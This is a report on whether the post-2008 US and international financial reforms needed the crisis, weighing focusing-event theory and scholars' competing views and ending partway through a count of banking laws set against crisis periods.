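# Did the Post-2008 Financial Reforms Need a Crisis?

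## The reforms, and what it would mean for them to need a crisis

The main financial reforms after 2008 were the Dodd-Frank Act, a United States law of 2010; Basel III, an international agreement on bank rules from the same year; and the designation of systemically important firms, which must follow stricter rules because their failure could damage the whole financial system. All three followed the collapse of September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the US government rescued the insurer AIG. Scholars of law and politics disagree about whether governments could have adopted the reforms without that collapse. A similar question arises in AI policy, where some people expect serious regulation only after a warning shot, meaning an AI incident or demonstration that falls short of irreversible catastrophe but makes larger dangers plain to governments and the public.

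### The crisis

The trouble began in American mortgages. During years of double-digit growth in house prices, lenders had relaxed their standards, and large financial firms had used borrowed money to build speculative positions on top of the loans. The housing market started to cool in 2006. A setback in a $1 trillion segment of it then produced losses many times as large, according to *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service. Financial distress set in from August 2007 and was worst in September 2008. That month, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the federally chartered companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages. The investment bank Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America. Lehman filed for bankruptcy after officials failed to find it a buyer, and a money market fund that held Lehman's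 debt announced losses, which set off a run on similar funds. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, lent AIG $85 billion. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue programme at the start of October. US unemployment later reached 10%.

In this report, "the 2008 collapse" means the events of September 2008, and "the 2007–09 crisis" means the whole period of distress that began in August 2007. The distinction matters because a reform that officials were already drafting in the spring of 2008 may have needed the crisis but not the collapse.

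### What the reforms did

Before the crisis, no US agency was responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole. Each regulator watched its own kind of firm, and risk could build up in the gaps between them. Dodd-Frank gave the job to a committee rather than a single powerful regulator. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary as chair, the heads of eight federal agencies, and an insurance expert appointed by the president. The council looks for threats to the system but has few powers of its own. The strongest is designating a firm as systemically important, whatever its legal form. The Fed then applies stricter rules to that firm, including annual stress tests, a cap on exposure to any one trading partner (25% of capital), and a "living will" that explains how to wind the firm down. The original law also applied the stricter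 rules automatically to every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets. Economists call such rules macroprudential regulation because they aim to keep the whole system stable, rather than each individual firm.

Orderly liquidation is a way to close a large financial firm that is not a bank. In September 2008 officials could let such a firm go bankrupt, as Lehman did, or lend it public money, as the Fed did with AIG. The act added a third option, modelled on the existing procedure for failed banks. Once officials find that a firm's failure would endanger the financial system, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can take it over and wind it down. Congress also limited the Fed's emergency lending to broad programmes, so it can no longer lend to a single company.

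Other parts of the act dealt with particular markets. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset and which two parties agree privately, not on an exchange. AIG had sold many credit default swaps, a kind of derivative that works like insurance on debt, and could not produce the collateral it owed on them. The act pushed more derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller, collect collateral from both and bear the loss if one defaults. Traders must report the contracts that stay private. The Volcker rule, named after the former Fed chairman Paul Volcker, bars banks from most trading on their own account and most investment in hedge funds. A new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over duties that several agencies had shared and none had treated as its main job. The Congressional Research Service calls the act the most comprehensive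 financial reform since the 1930s.

Basel III comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The committee cannot make law. The BIS's *Basel III* explains that the committee's standards are minimums for internationally active banks, and that its members commit to applying them at home. The agreement mainly concerns capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. Losses fall on capital before they reach depositors and other creditors, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. The BIS's *Overview of Basel III and related post-crisis reforms* (2017) describes higher minimum amounts of capital and better quality, which in practice means more common shares and fewer instruments that only resemble them.

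A well-capitalised bank can still fail if its lenders all ask for their money in the same week. Basel III therefore added liquidity rules, which require banks to hold assets that they can sell quickly and to rely less on very short-term loans. BIS's *Financial regulatory reform* pointed out that some of the package revised older standards and some of it introduced rules where none had existed. The committee had already issued a short-term package in 2009, with higher capital requirements for securitisations (bundles of loans resold to investors) and for trading risk. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, refers to that package by its informal name, "Basel 2.5".

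Designation is split across these reforms. In the United States, the council designates firms under Dodd-Frank. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up in 2009, publishes a list of globally important banks, which must hold extra capital.

### How a sudden event can change policy

Political scientists call something like Lehman's failure a "focusing event." John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book, and Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. In Birkland's sense, a focusing event is sudden, relatively rare, and either does harm or points to greater harm to come. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

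The 2008 collapse was sudden, as Lehman went from troubled to bankrupt over a weekend, but the 2007–09 crisis had already been running for a year. Both were rare and indisputably harmful. The last comparable panic in the United States was the wave of bank runs in the Great Depression. Between then and the early 2000s, the financial system absorbed many failures and crashes with little damage to the wider economy, usually after the Fed announced that it was ready to lend.

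The clause about place is harder to meet. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, checked COVID-19 against Birkland's definition and concluded that it fails this clause because a pandemic has no bounded location. A worldwide banking panic doesn't have one either. It could meet the clause if everyone who depends on the financial system counted as a community of interest, but that is nearly everyone. As for simultaneous knowledge, officials who spent the weekend looking for a buyer for Lehman were only slightly ahead of the press. Academics and central bankers had studied the danger of a system-wide failure for much longer, though few of them expected one.

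DeLeo and colleagues later replaced the sharp line between sudden events and slow trends with a scale. They sort events by how fast signs of trouble build up and how long the effects last, and they suggest that recessions, like pandemics, are among the long ones. On that scheme, the 2008 collapse is a spike inside a long crisis. Long crises give lawmakers several chances to legislate, and they tend to use the early ones for relief. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and the third quarter of 2020. These laws paid for testing, stimulus and aid, or loosened existing programmes, and none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. Similarly, the $700 billion programme Congress passed in October 2008 was a rescue, and the reform law came almost two years later.

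Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will have an effect. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference draft, Birkland (2019) explains that the effect usually becomes visible over the following two years. Dodd-Frank became law just inside that span, 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. But if we call 2008 a focusing event because reforms followed it, we cannot also use that label to explain the reforms.

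An explanation needs some account of how attention turns into law, and Kingdon's is the most widely used. He described policymaking as three largely separate streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise them as the problems that compete for officials' attention, the ideas and solutions developed inside and outside government, and the political conditions, such as the party balance and the public mood. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to join the three, and Kingdon gave that role to the policy entrepreneur, a person or group that puts time and reputation into promoting a proposal and waits for a chance to get it passed.

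Policy windows do not stay open long enough for anyone to design a solution from nothing. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that proposals often have to exist before an issue gets attention, and that most windows close unused. In the United States, the problem became unmistakable in September 2008, and the politics shifted in November, when the Democrats won the presidency and enlarged their majorities in Congress. The Treasury under Henry Paulson had already published a blueprint for reorganising the regulators in March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, and the Obama administration issued its own plan in June 2009. Crediting the collapse with the reform therefore requires explaining how much the election contributed, and whether it would have gone the same way without the collapse.

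Kingdon also observed that events close together in time strengthen one another. When he interviewed transport specialists, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year. People can dismiss a single disaster as a fluke. In September 2008, the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman's failure, AIG's rescue and the run on money market funds all happened within a few weeks, which made it very hard to blame a single badly managed firm.

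Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that policy in most areas changes little for years and then changes a great deal at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace this to limited attention. A government faces thousands of issues and leaves most of them to small communities of specialists, officials and interest groups, which make modest adjustments and resist large ones. Congress and the president can handle only a few issues at a time. Big changes tend to come when an issue reaches them, outsiders join in, and people begin to describe the subject in a new way. Civilian nuclear power, for example, lost its protected position when opponents replaced its image of progress and expertise with one of danger.

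Under this theory, policy can change suddenly without a disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand, where steadily dropping grains eventually cause a landslide, and they hold that a sudden change can follow either "a mighty blow" or minor events that add up. Their example is American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together amid urban riots. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. No single event played the role that Lehman's collapse plays in accounts of Dodd-Frank. Baumgartner and colleagues do treat a place on the national agenda as a precondition for change on that scale, but it does not guarantee reform, which is often blunted when decisions are made.

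The record of disasters is just as uneven. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda. The extent of the change depends on the kind of event and on who makes up the policy community, because groups try to widen or contain the argument afterward. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups went to congressional hearings more often and named the spill whenever they could, while oil companies appeared less often and talked about spills in general. Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, the industry came forward. The accident had done no visible damage, so the industry's representatives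 could present it as proof that layered safety systems work. School shootings draw enormous attention but seldom change policy much. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, also makes the point that not every event works as one.

### Necessary, sufficient, and for what

A cause is sufficient if the outcome is bound to follow from it, and necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it. Research on focusing events clearly shows that they are not sufficient. Birkland writes that events do not create new policies by themselves, and the school shootings support his claim. The post-2008 reforms may still have needed a crisis, even if the crisis could not have produced them alone. It is also possible that a different kind of event might have led to the same reforms.

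The claim that the reforms needed a crisis can mean two things. It can mean that Congress does not pass laws of this kind without a financial crisis, which can be tested against a long list of past laws. It can also mean that these particular reforms needed the 2008 crisis, which can only be assessed by making a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The answers can differ, since a reform that usually needs a crisis might have been close to passing without one in 2008.

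Birkland distinguishes events that break a deadlock from events that speed up a trend already under way, which helps in analyzing a single case. Without the event, a deadlocked reform might never happen, while a reform already under way would happen later. A dramatic event near the end of a process can also easily get credit for the whole process, even if it had little influence. Baumgartner and Jones found that the American nuclear power industry's protected position had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many believe ended the industry's growth.

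Whether the reforms "needed" the collapse therefore depends on what one means by the reforms. There are four versions of the question:

- Would there have been any reform, in the sense of some real tightening of financial rules?
- Would there have been reform on this scale, covering nearly every financial market and regulator at once?
- Would it have come by 2010?
- Would it have had this content, such as orderly liquidation, a consumer bureau and a liquidity standard for banks?

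If the collapse was necessary for any reform at all, the other three versions of the claim are also true. The reverse does not hold, because without Lehman's failure Congress might still have passed a narrower law in 2010, or an equally broad one in 2015 with different contents. Each version can also be applied to the whole 2007–09 crisis instead of the collapse. That makes it harder to assess, because it means imagining away the mortgage losses and the recession too.

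Nobody can rerun 2008 without the collapse, but several kinds of evidence can help show whether the reforms needed a crisis. The most direct is proposals from before the collapse. If a bill was already gaining votes, that would suggest the reform did not need a crisis. Repeated failure would be only weak evidence that it did, since the Oil Pollution Act also looked hopeless until it passed. When a proposal was made matters as much as how it fared. Paulson's blueprint of March 2008 shows that the Treasury did not need the collapse to think about reform, but not that it would have done so in a calm year.

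Smaller shocks can help show how the size of a crisis affects reform. If the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, or the failures and crashes of earlier decades, led to small reforms, then the size of the response may depend on the size of the shock. If they led to none, reform may require a shock above some threshold. DeLeo and colleagues draw on research on floods and other disasters, in which repeated experience tends to create opportunities for reform more than any single event does. If the same is true of finance, the earlier shocks may have helped make the 2010 reforms possible even where no law followed them.

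Canada and Australia came through the crisis without the failure of a major bank, and both adopted Basel III, so a country can tighten its bank rules without a banking collapse of its own. But both sit on the Basel Committee, whose members had committed themselves to the new standards, and their regulators had watched Lehman fail. Comparing countries therefore cannot show what regulators would have agreed to if no country had suffered a banking collapse.

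The best evidence on content comes from comparing provisions within Dodd-Frank, since they all went through the same Congress after the same collapse. Differences between them must come from something else, such as the age of the idea or the strength of its supporters and opponents. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues note in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that policy entrepreneurs routinely argue that a disaster would have been milder "if only" the government had adopted their measure. That argument can be stretched to cover measures only loosely related to the disaster, as happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many provisions of the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law that Congress passed within weeks, had been on the political right's wish list for years, and the aviation security measures that followed covered much more than cockpit doors and passenger screening.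 Orderly liquidation responds directly to what happened to Lehman and AIG, so it is hard to imagine its passage without something like those failures. Supporters of provisions with a looser link to September 2008 used the opportunity that the collapse created, but a change of government might have given them another.

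## Three views on whether the crisis was necessary

Almost all scholars of financial regulation accept that major laws tend to follow crashes, but they disagree about the role crashes play. Some believe that strict financial laws fail in ordinary times and pass only when a crisis upsets the usual balance of power. Others believe that Congress reacts to many kinds of surprise, of which a financial crisis is just one. Those in the middle believe that the 2008 collapse determined the timing and size of the reforms, while older proposals and the party in power determined their content.

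### Only a crisis could do it

In the 1990s computers were making share trading faster and cheaper, and lawyers wondered whether new regulation would follow. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, a short 1997 paper on three centuries of English and American history, the legal historian Stuart Banner doubted it. Express stagecoaches, the telegraph and the telephone had each sped up trading, but no burst of regulation followed any of them. New regulation had followed crashes instead. Every eighteenth-century English securities law, and every proposal for one, came straight after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American law in 1792, after that year's crash, and the federal securities acts of the early 1930s followed the crash of 1929.

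Banner argues that some people are always hostile to speculators but usually lack allies. Thomas Jefferson was already complaining in August 1791 that money was leaving commerce and farming for gambling in stocks. Such complaints have little effect while prices rise, because too many people are making money, but a crash turns many of the market's defenders into critics.

Banner calls this a general trend, not an absolute rule, and his dates include an exception. English prices fell between 1758 and 1762, but Parliament considered no new regulation until 1771. He also writes about securities trading, which is only part of what Dodd-Frank covers. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* tests the same idea much more widely, using more than 2,000 episodes of scandal in 26 countries.

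A historical pattern doesn't explain why reform should need a crash. For that, this view relies on an argument about political power. Larry Wall (2015), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, sets out most of its steps:

1. A bill can die in many places. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, the president must normally sign it, and a committee can keep it from ever reaching a vote. In each Congress since 1973, only 2% to 7% of bills have become law.
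2. Firms adapt to existing rules, and some come to profit from them, for instance because they can comply more cheaply than a new competitor could. These firms know what they would lose from a change.
3. The people who would gain from stricter rules are scattered, and many don't know that they would gain. Most voters find the subject remote.
4. In ordinary times, therefore, the opponents of a strict law can usually stop it.
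5. A crisis reverses the odds. Identifiable victims demand a response and the public supports them, while the firms that would normally resist are under suspicion and may be short of money.
6. Nothing else reverses the odds to the same degree, so a strict and wide-ranging law needs a crisis.

The earlier steps explain why a crisis helps, but only the last step implies that one is necessary. Wall does not claim that a crisis is necessary. He writes that restrictive laws "tend" to follow a scandal or crisis.

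Wall also has to explain two large laws that Congress passed in calm years. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let banks expand across state lines, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks, securities firms and insurers combine. Both loosened the rules, and Wall argues that the usual opponents had less reason to fight because the old rules no longer protected anyone. Most states had already opened their borders to outside banks, and the Fed had reinterpreted the law to let banks do a good deal of investment banking.

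Another of Wall's examples fits the argument less well. Congress once gave depositors priority over other creditors of a failed bank, mainly because the projected savings to the deposit insurer would offset part of the federal budget deficit. Passing that rule did not require public anger at banks. A single technical rule can evidently pass as part of a larger bill on another subject, so the argument is much stronger for reform on the scale of Dodd-Frank than for reform of any size.

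*The political economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), by John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, opens with the claim that "only after a catastrophic market collapse" can legislators and regulators overcome the financial industry and adopt comprehensive reform. Coffee relies on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, cohesive groups usually defeat large, loose ones. In a summary of the article, he describes investors as what Olson called a latent group, one with many members and little organisation. Organising them takes time and money, which Coffee argues politicians and activists will spend only after a major crisis.

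Coffee thinks rules against systemic risk are especially hard to pass. Pension funds and unions often speak for investors when the issue is fraud. But limiting systemic risk can mean less lending and fewer jobs, so these groups may side with the banks. Coffee calls preventing systemic risk a "political orphan." If he is right, rules against systemic risk depend on a crisis more than ordinary investor protection does.

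He also expects the reforms to fade along with the anger that produced them. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) calls this cycle the regulatory sine curve. After a crisis, Congress passes strict laws, and the industry quietly works to weaken them once the public has moved on. If a reform weakens as soon as public attention falls, that is some evidence that it depended on that attention.

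Coffee traces the cycle back to 1720, when Parliament responded to the South Sea Bubble by banning joint-stock companies that had no royal charter. This first example is a poor illustration of the public defeating an industry because, as he notes, the leading firm, the South Sea Company, supported the ban to get rid of its competitors.

### Romano and Coffee on the quality of crisis laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, agrees with Coffee that crises produce the major laws but thinks the laws are mostly bad. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2014) argues that Congress acts during a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and therefore adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. In her view, the resulting law is bound to have flaws because financial markets keep changing, partly in response to the rules. The law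 then stays in force because repealing a statute is as hard as passing one. Each crisis adds more regulation, a process Romano compares to a ratchet that turns only one way.

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano attributes the haste to legislators' wish to be re-elected. The press and the public want action, and legislators find it easier to justify having done something than waiting for the facts. Congress set up a commission in May 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis, but Dodd-Frank became law six months before it reported. The act also left some 400 rules for regulators to write. Romano suspects that this suits legislators, who can take credit for the rules that work and blame an agency for the rest.

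Her main example of a bad fit is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Congress copied one of its most expensive provisions, an outside audit of a company's internal controls, from a 1991 law on banks, and nobody asked whether it made sense for small companies in other industries. Similarly, Dodd-Frank makes companies disclose their use of "conflict minerals," which had nothing to do with the crisis, but leaves out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two major contributors to it.

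McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, sorts theories of this kind by the danger that most worries their proponents. Romano is close to those who think that lightly regulated markets work fairly well, that good rules are very hard to write, and that the main danger is overregulation after a crisis. Coffee is close to those who think that lightly regulated markets are deeply unstable and that the main danger is deregulation during a boom. McDonnell himself believes that governments make both mistakes, but that the United States has ended up with roughly the right amount of regulation over the long run.

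Romano's remedy is to put a sunset clause in every financial law that Congress passes in a crisis, so that the law expires after five or six years unless Congress passes it again. By then people should understand the crisis better and be able to see what the law has done. Because busy legislators might renew a law without reviewing it, she would have each law include tests of its effects, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. Congress and the president would appoint independent experts to apply those tests. If the congressional committees then did nothing, the experts' recommendation would automatically go to a vote.

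In the late 1970s, thirty-five American states passed sunset laws that required periodic reviews of their agencies. The reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others were run. Enthusiasm had faded by 1990 because the reviews took so much time and money.

Coffee objects that the industry would capture the review. He also argues that a sunset clause would let opponents end a reform by blocking its renewal, which is easier in Congress than winning a vote for repeal. He believes that flaws in crisis laws usually get fixed anyway, though he readily admits they exist. He thinks Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold for stricter supervision was probably too low, and that the audit rule in Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies too much. Romano replies that it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt even the smallest firms from that rule. She adds that if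 the industry really does control the regulators, a public review in Congress should be harder to capture than rulemaking inside an agency.

In her other reply, which bears on whether reform needs a crisis, she denies that business faces a scattered and helpless public. Unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers all lobby on financial law in good times and bad, and nine of the fifteen largest campaign donors between 1989 and 2014 were unions. Business is also often divided. Banks, securities firms and futures traders fought one another over derivatives rules throughout the 1990s.

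This is a fair answer to Coffee, but it weakens the argument that reform requires a crisis. If reformers already have money, organisation and divided opponents, they should sometimes win without one. Romano's version of the argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that Congress pays no attention to financial regulation until voters and the press force it to. A crisis may not be the only way to get that attention.

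### Crises as one trigger among many

Peter Conti-Brown and Brian Feinstein, legal scholars at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, think the crisis-legislation hypothesis is too narrow. They agree that something usually has to disturb the status quo before Congress acts. Finance is full of firms and agencies that would each lose from some change in the rules, and people fight harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. But they think that many kinds of event can provide the disturbance. They call their alternative the coalitions-and-contingencies framework, and it has four principles:

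- Unpredictable events prompt major financial laws. They include crises, but also scandals, close elections, mergers and pandemics, and it is nearly impossible to know in advance which event will work.
- Policy entrepreneurs turn the opening into a bill, but their proposals rarely survive the process intact.
- The coalitions that pass these laws are temporary. They often cut across party lines, and some fall apart before the final vote.
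- The resulting institutions are novel, because nobody designed them as a whole.

If proposals change this much on their way into law, Romano is wrong to describe Congress as adopting ready-made proposals. As evidence of novelty, Conti-Brown and Feinstein compare how independent different agencies are from the president and Congress. The eight federal financial regulators they compare have six different combinations of features, while 81 federal bodies of all kinds have only 35 combinations.

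Most of their evidence comes from seven case studies.

| Law | What it did | Trigger that Conti-Brown and Feinstein stress | Was there a financial crisis first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | Created the central bank | Hearings on Wall Street's power and the 1912 election | Yes, six years earlier |
| Banking Act, 1933 | Insured bank deposits, among other things | Bank panics and the national bank closure of March 1933 | Yes |
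| Bank Holding Company Act, 1956 | Restricted companies that own banks | The growth of one company, Transamerica | No |
| Savings and loan law, 1989 | Closed insolvent mortgage lenders and reorganised their regulators | President George H. W. Bush's decision to make it a priority | Yes, for most of the decade |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | Let banks, securities firms and insurers combine | The merger of Citicorp and Travelers | No |
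| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Reformed most of financial regulation | The 2007–09 crisis | Yes |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Gave the Treasury $454 billion to support Fed lending, among other things | The COVID-19 pandemic | Not in the usual sense |

The 1999 law best illustrates how a chance event can trigger reform. Congress had seriously considered changing the old separation between banks and other financial firms about once every two years since 1979, and each time some part of the industry blocked it. On 30 March 1998, *Business Week* gave reform a "fat chance" of passing that year. A week later, Citicorp and the insurance group Travelers announced a merger. Under existing law, the combined company would have had to sell much of its insurance business within two to five years. Citicorp, which had opposed several earlier bills, now lobbied hard for one, and the law passed in November 1999.

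This case is limited as evidence about Dodd-Frank, though, because the most powerful firm in the industry wanted the 1999 law. The argument that a crisis is necessary concerns laws that the industry resists, so someone can hold it and still accept the example of Gramm-Leach-Bliley, as Wall does.

The law of 1989 is good evidence that a crisis is not sufficient for reform. Savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, had been failing since the early 1980s. They were influential in every congressional district, and Congress let insolvent ones stay open. Closing them in 1985 would have cost around $15 billion. By the time Congress acted, the taxpayers' share was more than $160 billion. Neither candidate made much of the issue in the 1988 election, but Bush sent Congress a plan soon after taking office, and it passed within months. The law is much weaker evidence that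 a crisis is unnecessary, because Bush would have had nothing to propose without the failures.

The Federal Reserve Act raises a similar problem. Conti-Brown and Feinstein point out that Congress responded to the Panic of 1907 with a modest law in 1908, and that the Fed owed its final shape to Woodrow Wilson's victory in the 1912 election. Wilson placed a government board in Washington over largely private regional banks, which earlier planners had not wanted. But the 1908 law also created the commission that studied central banks around the world, and Wilson's party later borrowed heavily from the commission's plan. The panic therefore still helps explain the Act six years later, even if it did not determine the result.

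That leaves the Bank Holding Company Act as the one case of Congress tightening the rules in a quiet period. Transamerica owned banks in several western states, including the largest in California, as well as insurers and other businesses. Federal regulators told it to stop buying banks, and it ignored them. The Fed sued under antitrust law and lost. Smaller banks that feared Transamerica and liberal senators who distrusted big business then worked together to get the act through Congress.

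This is a modest counterexample to the claim that strict laws always need a crisis. Bills on the subject had been before Congress for about twenty years. By the end, the Fed largely opposed the law it had asked for, and President Eisenhower complained as he signed it that the exemptions defeated much of its purpose. A powerful part of the industry also supported it. This suggests that Congress can pass a tighter rule in calm times when some firms want it imposed on others, which is less encouraging for a reform that covers nearly every financial firm at once.

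Conti-Brown and Feinstein accept that Dodd-Frank is "quintessential crisis legislation," but they dispute how much the crisis explains. In March 2008, after the rescue of Bear Stearns, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Fed Chair Ben Bernanke asked a leading congressman for a way to wind down large financial firms, and nothing came of it. The idea succeeded later, when Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, took it up. Conti-Brown and Feinstein infer that a crisis achieves little without a skilled policy entrepreneur. But Lehman had failed in the meantime, so the idea may equally have succeeded because the shock was larger.

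Their list of triggers includes congressional elections, which happen every two years, and mergers, which happen all the time, so some surprising event will precede almost any law. If nobody can say beforehand which events count, it is hard to see what evidence would refute the first principle. The framework is more convincing as an objection to the iron law than as an alternative explanation.

### Lasting bargains

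The financial historians Charles Calomiris and Stephen Haber reject both accounts. In their book *Fragile by Design*, they describe banking law as the result of a long-running "game of bank bargains" between whoever controls the government and groups such as bankers, shareholders, borrowers and depositors. The political system determines which groups must be included and which can be ignored. The winning alliance writes rules that suit its members, and it can last for generations. For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the American alliance consisted of small banks and farmers. Later, very large banks allied with urban activists who wanted more lending in their communities.

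On this theory, a crisis should change the rules only as far as the alliance allows. The theory gives surprises less weight than Conti-Brown and Feinstein do, and public anger less weight than Coffee does. Its best evidence from 2010 is probably that Dodd-Frank did not reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although both were under government control by then. Coffee's explanation is that a vast majority in Congress wanted mortgages to remain easy to get, which is what Calomiris and Haber would expect.

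Conti-Brown and Feinstein reply that the alliances in their cases were not lasting. The small banks and liberals of 1956 had been enemies during the New Deal, and not all of them supported the final bill. In 1989, standard political and economic variables correctly predicted only 58% of House members' votes on the two main roll calls. Most bankers fought deposit insurance in 1933.

The deposit insurance case is less clear, however. Henry Steagall, its champion in the House, wanted it largely because it would protect small local banks from larger ones with many branches. This closely fits the alliance of small banks and rural voters that Calomiris and Haber describe. Their theory explains the consumer bureau less well, since Congress created it even though most of the financial industry opposed it.

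### The crisis set the timing and scale

The middle position takes something from all of these accounts. It starts from the fact, which Romano considers a fault, that Congress uses existing proposals in a crisis. Wall concludes from this that policy analysts do most of their useful work before a crisis. If both are right, much of the content of a crisis law predates the law, and often the crisis too.

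Which proposals become law still depends on who holds power. Romano notes that earlier crisis laws passed with unanimous or nearly unanimous support, whereas Dodd-Frank passed on a party-line vote. Public anger in 2010 was not strong enough to make Republicans vote for the Democrats' bill. A Republican Congress facing the same anger might have passed a law, but there is little reason to think it would have passed Dodd-Frank.

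Coffee also argues that because a single party can control the US government, reform advances quickly when Democrats win after a crisis and is rolled back quickly when Republicans take over. Both happen more slowly in the European Union, which no single party controls. Even the reforms of the 1930s, his model of crisis legislation, had to wait until Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, more than three years after the crash.

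According to *Dodd-Frank*, a paper from the Sheffield Political Economy Research Institute, the structure of American policymaking kept Congress from passing a more ambitious law. Disagreements among financial firms also weakened their opposition to the consumer bureau, which let its supporters push it through. Both the policymaking structure and the rivalries between firms existed before September 2008.

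On this view, the collapse supplied attention and urgency. These explain when the reforms passed, since the opportunity would not last long. They also help explain why the package was so large. Wall points out that when Congress has to act before it understands a crisis, it has reason to adopt many measures at once, hoping that the useful ones are among them. In calmer conditions, some of the provisions might have passed one by one over a decade or more, and others might never have won a majority.

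The weak point of this view is its assumption that the collapse did not affect which party held power. Lehman failed seven weeks before the 2008 election. If the collapse gave the Democrats the large majorities they used to pass Dodd-Frank, then it also influenced the law's content through the voters. Some of the proposals were also tied to the crisis. Paulson and Bernanke went to Congress about winding down large firms only after Bear Stearns had nearly failed. That idea may not have needed the later collapse, but it is hard to attribute to a calm period.

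### Where the views disagree on the facts

The simplest disagreement is about how often Congress tightens financial rules in quiet times. Laws like the Bank Holding Company Act, which passed without a crisis, should be rare if reform needs a crisis and common if crises are one trigger among many. The answer depends heavily on how "crisis" and "major law" are defined, so both terms need definitions before the laws can be counted.

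The years before August 2007 also test the three views. Coffee would expect proposals to fail because the industry opposed them, regardless of their merit or who promoted them. Conti-Brown and Feinstein would expect the outcome to depend on individuals and accidents, with some proposals coming close to passing. The middle position holds only if the main ideas existed by then, whether or not they had any chance of passing, and the provisions of 2010 resemble them. Conti-Brown and Feinstein say such a resemblance is rare.

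The thirteen months between August 2007 and the failure of Lehman matter because there was already a crisis but not yet a collapse. If Congress was moving towards broad reform by the summer of 2008, the events of September mostly changed how quickly reform came. If Congress was passing only emergency measures, a moderate crisis was apparently not enough to produce broad reform.

The last disagreement is about how well the Democrats would have done in the 2008 election without the collapse. The larger their victory would have been, the more of Dodd-Frank's content can be credited to the party rather than the crisis.

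## Do major US banking laws follow financial crises?

Since 1927, Congress has passed important banking laws about twice as often during and just after financial crises as at other times. More than half still came in calm years, but few of those laws made the rules stricter.

Case studies cannot establish whether major US banking laws tend to follow financial crises, because scholars choose their cases. Conti-Brown and Feinstein (2021), in *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation*, picked seven laws to balance periods and subjects, and they do not claim to cover every major one. A fairer test starts with separate lists of laws and crises that other people compiled for other purposes.

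### Romano's 25 laws

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, ran a test of this kind. She took her list of crises from economists who date them by severe stress in the banks and by government intervention. They count three in the modern United States: the Great Depression (1929–33), the savings and loan crisis (1984–91) and the 2007–09 crisis, which they extend to 2010. She took her laws from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of the most important banking statutes and removed any that were not specifically about banking, such as Sarbanes-Oxley. That left 25, the first from 1927 and the last Dodd-Frank.

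Romano calls a law crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a crisis or within two years of its end. Two years is the length of a single Congress and leaves time for an election to change who is in power. By this rule, ten of the laws are crisis-driven and fifteen are not. A one-year limit would reclassify only two laws, from 1935 and 1993, both of which completed work that earlier crisis laws had begun. The rule uses only dates, so it cannot show that a crisis caused any particular law.

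The counts below come from her list. Each crisis window includes the two years after the crisis, except the last, which ends in 2010 because the data end there.

| Period | Years | Years with a law | Laws | Laws per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression window, 1929–35 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Savings and loan window, 1984–93 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 2007–09 crisis window, 2007–10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
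| All crisis windows | 21 | 10 | 10 | 0.48 |
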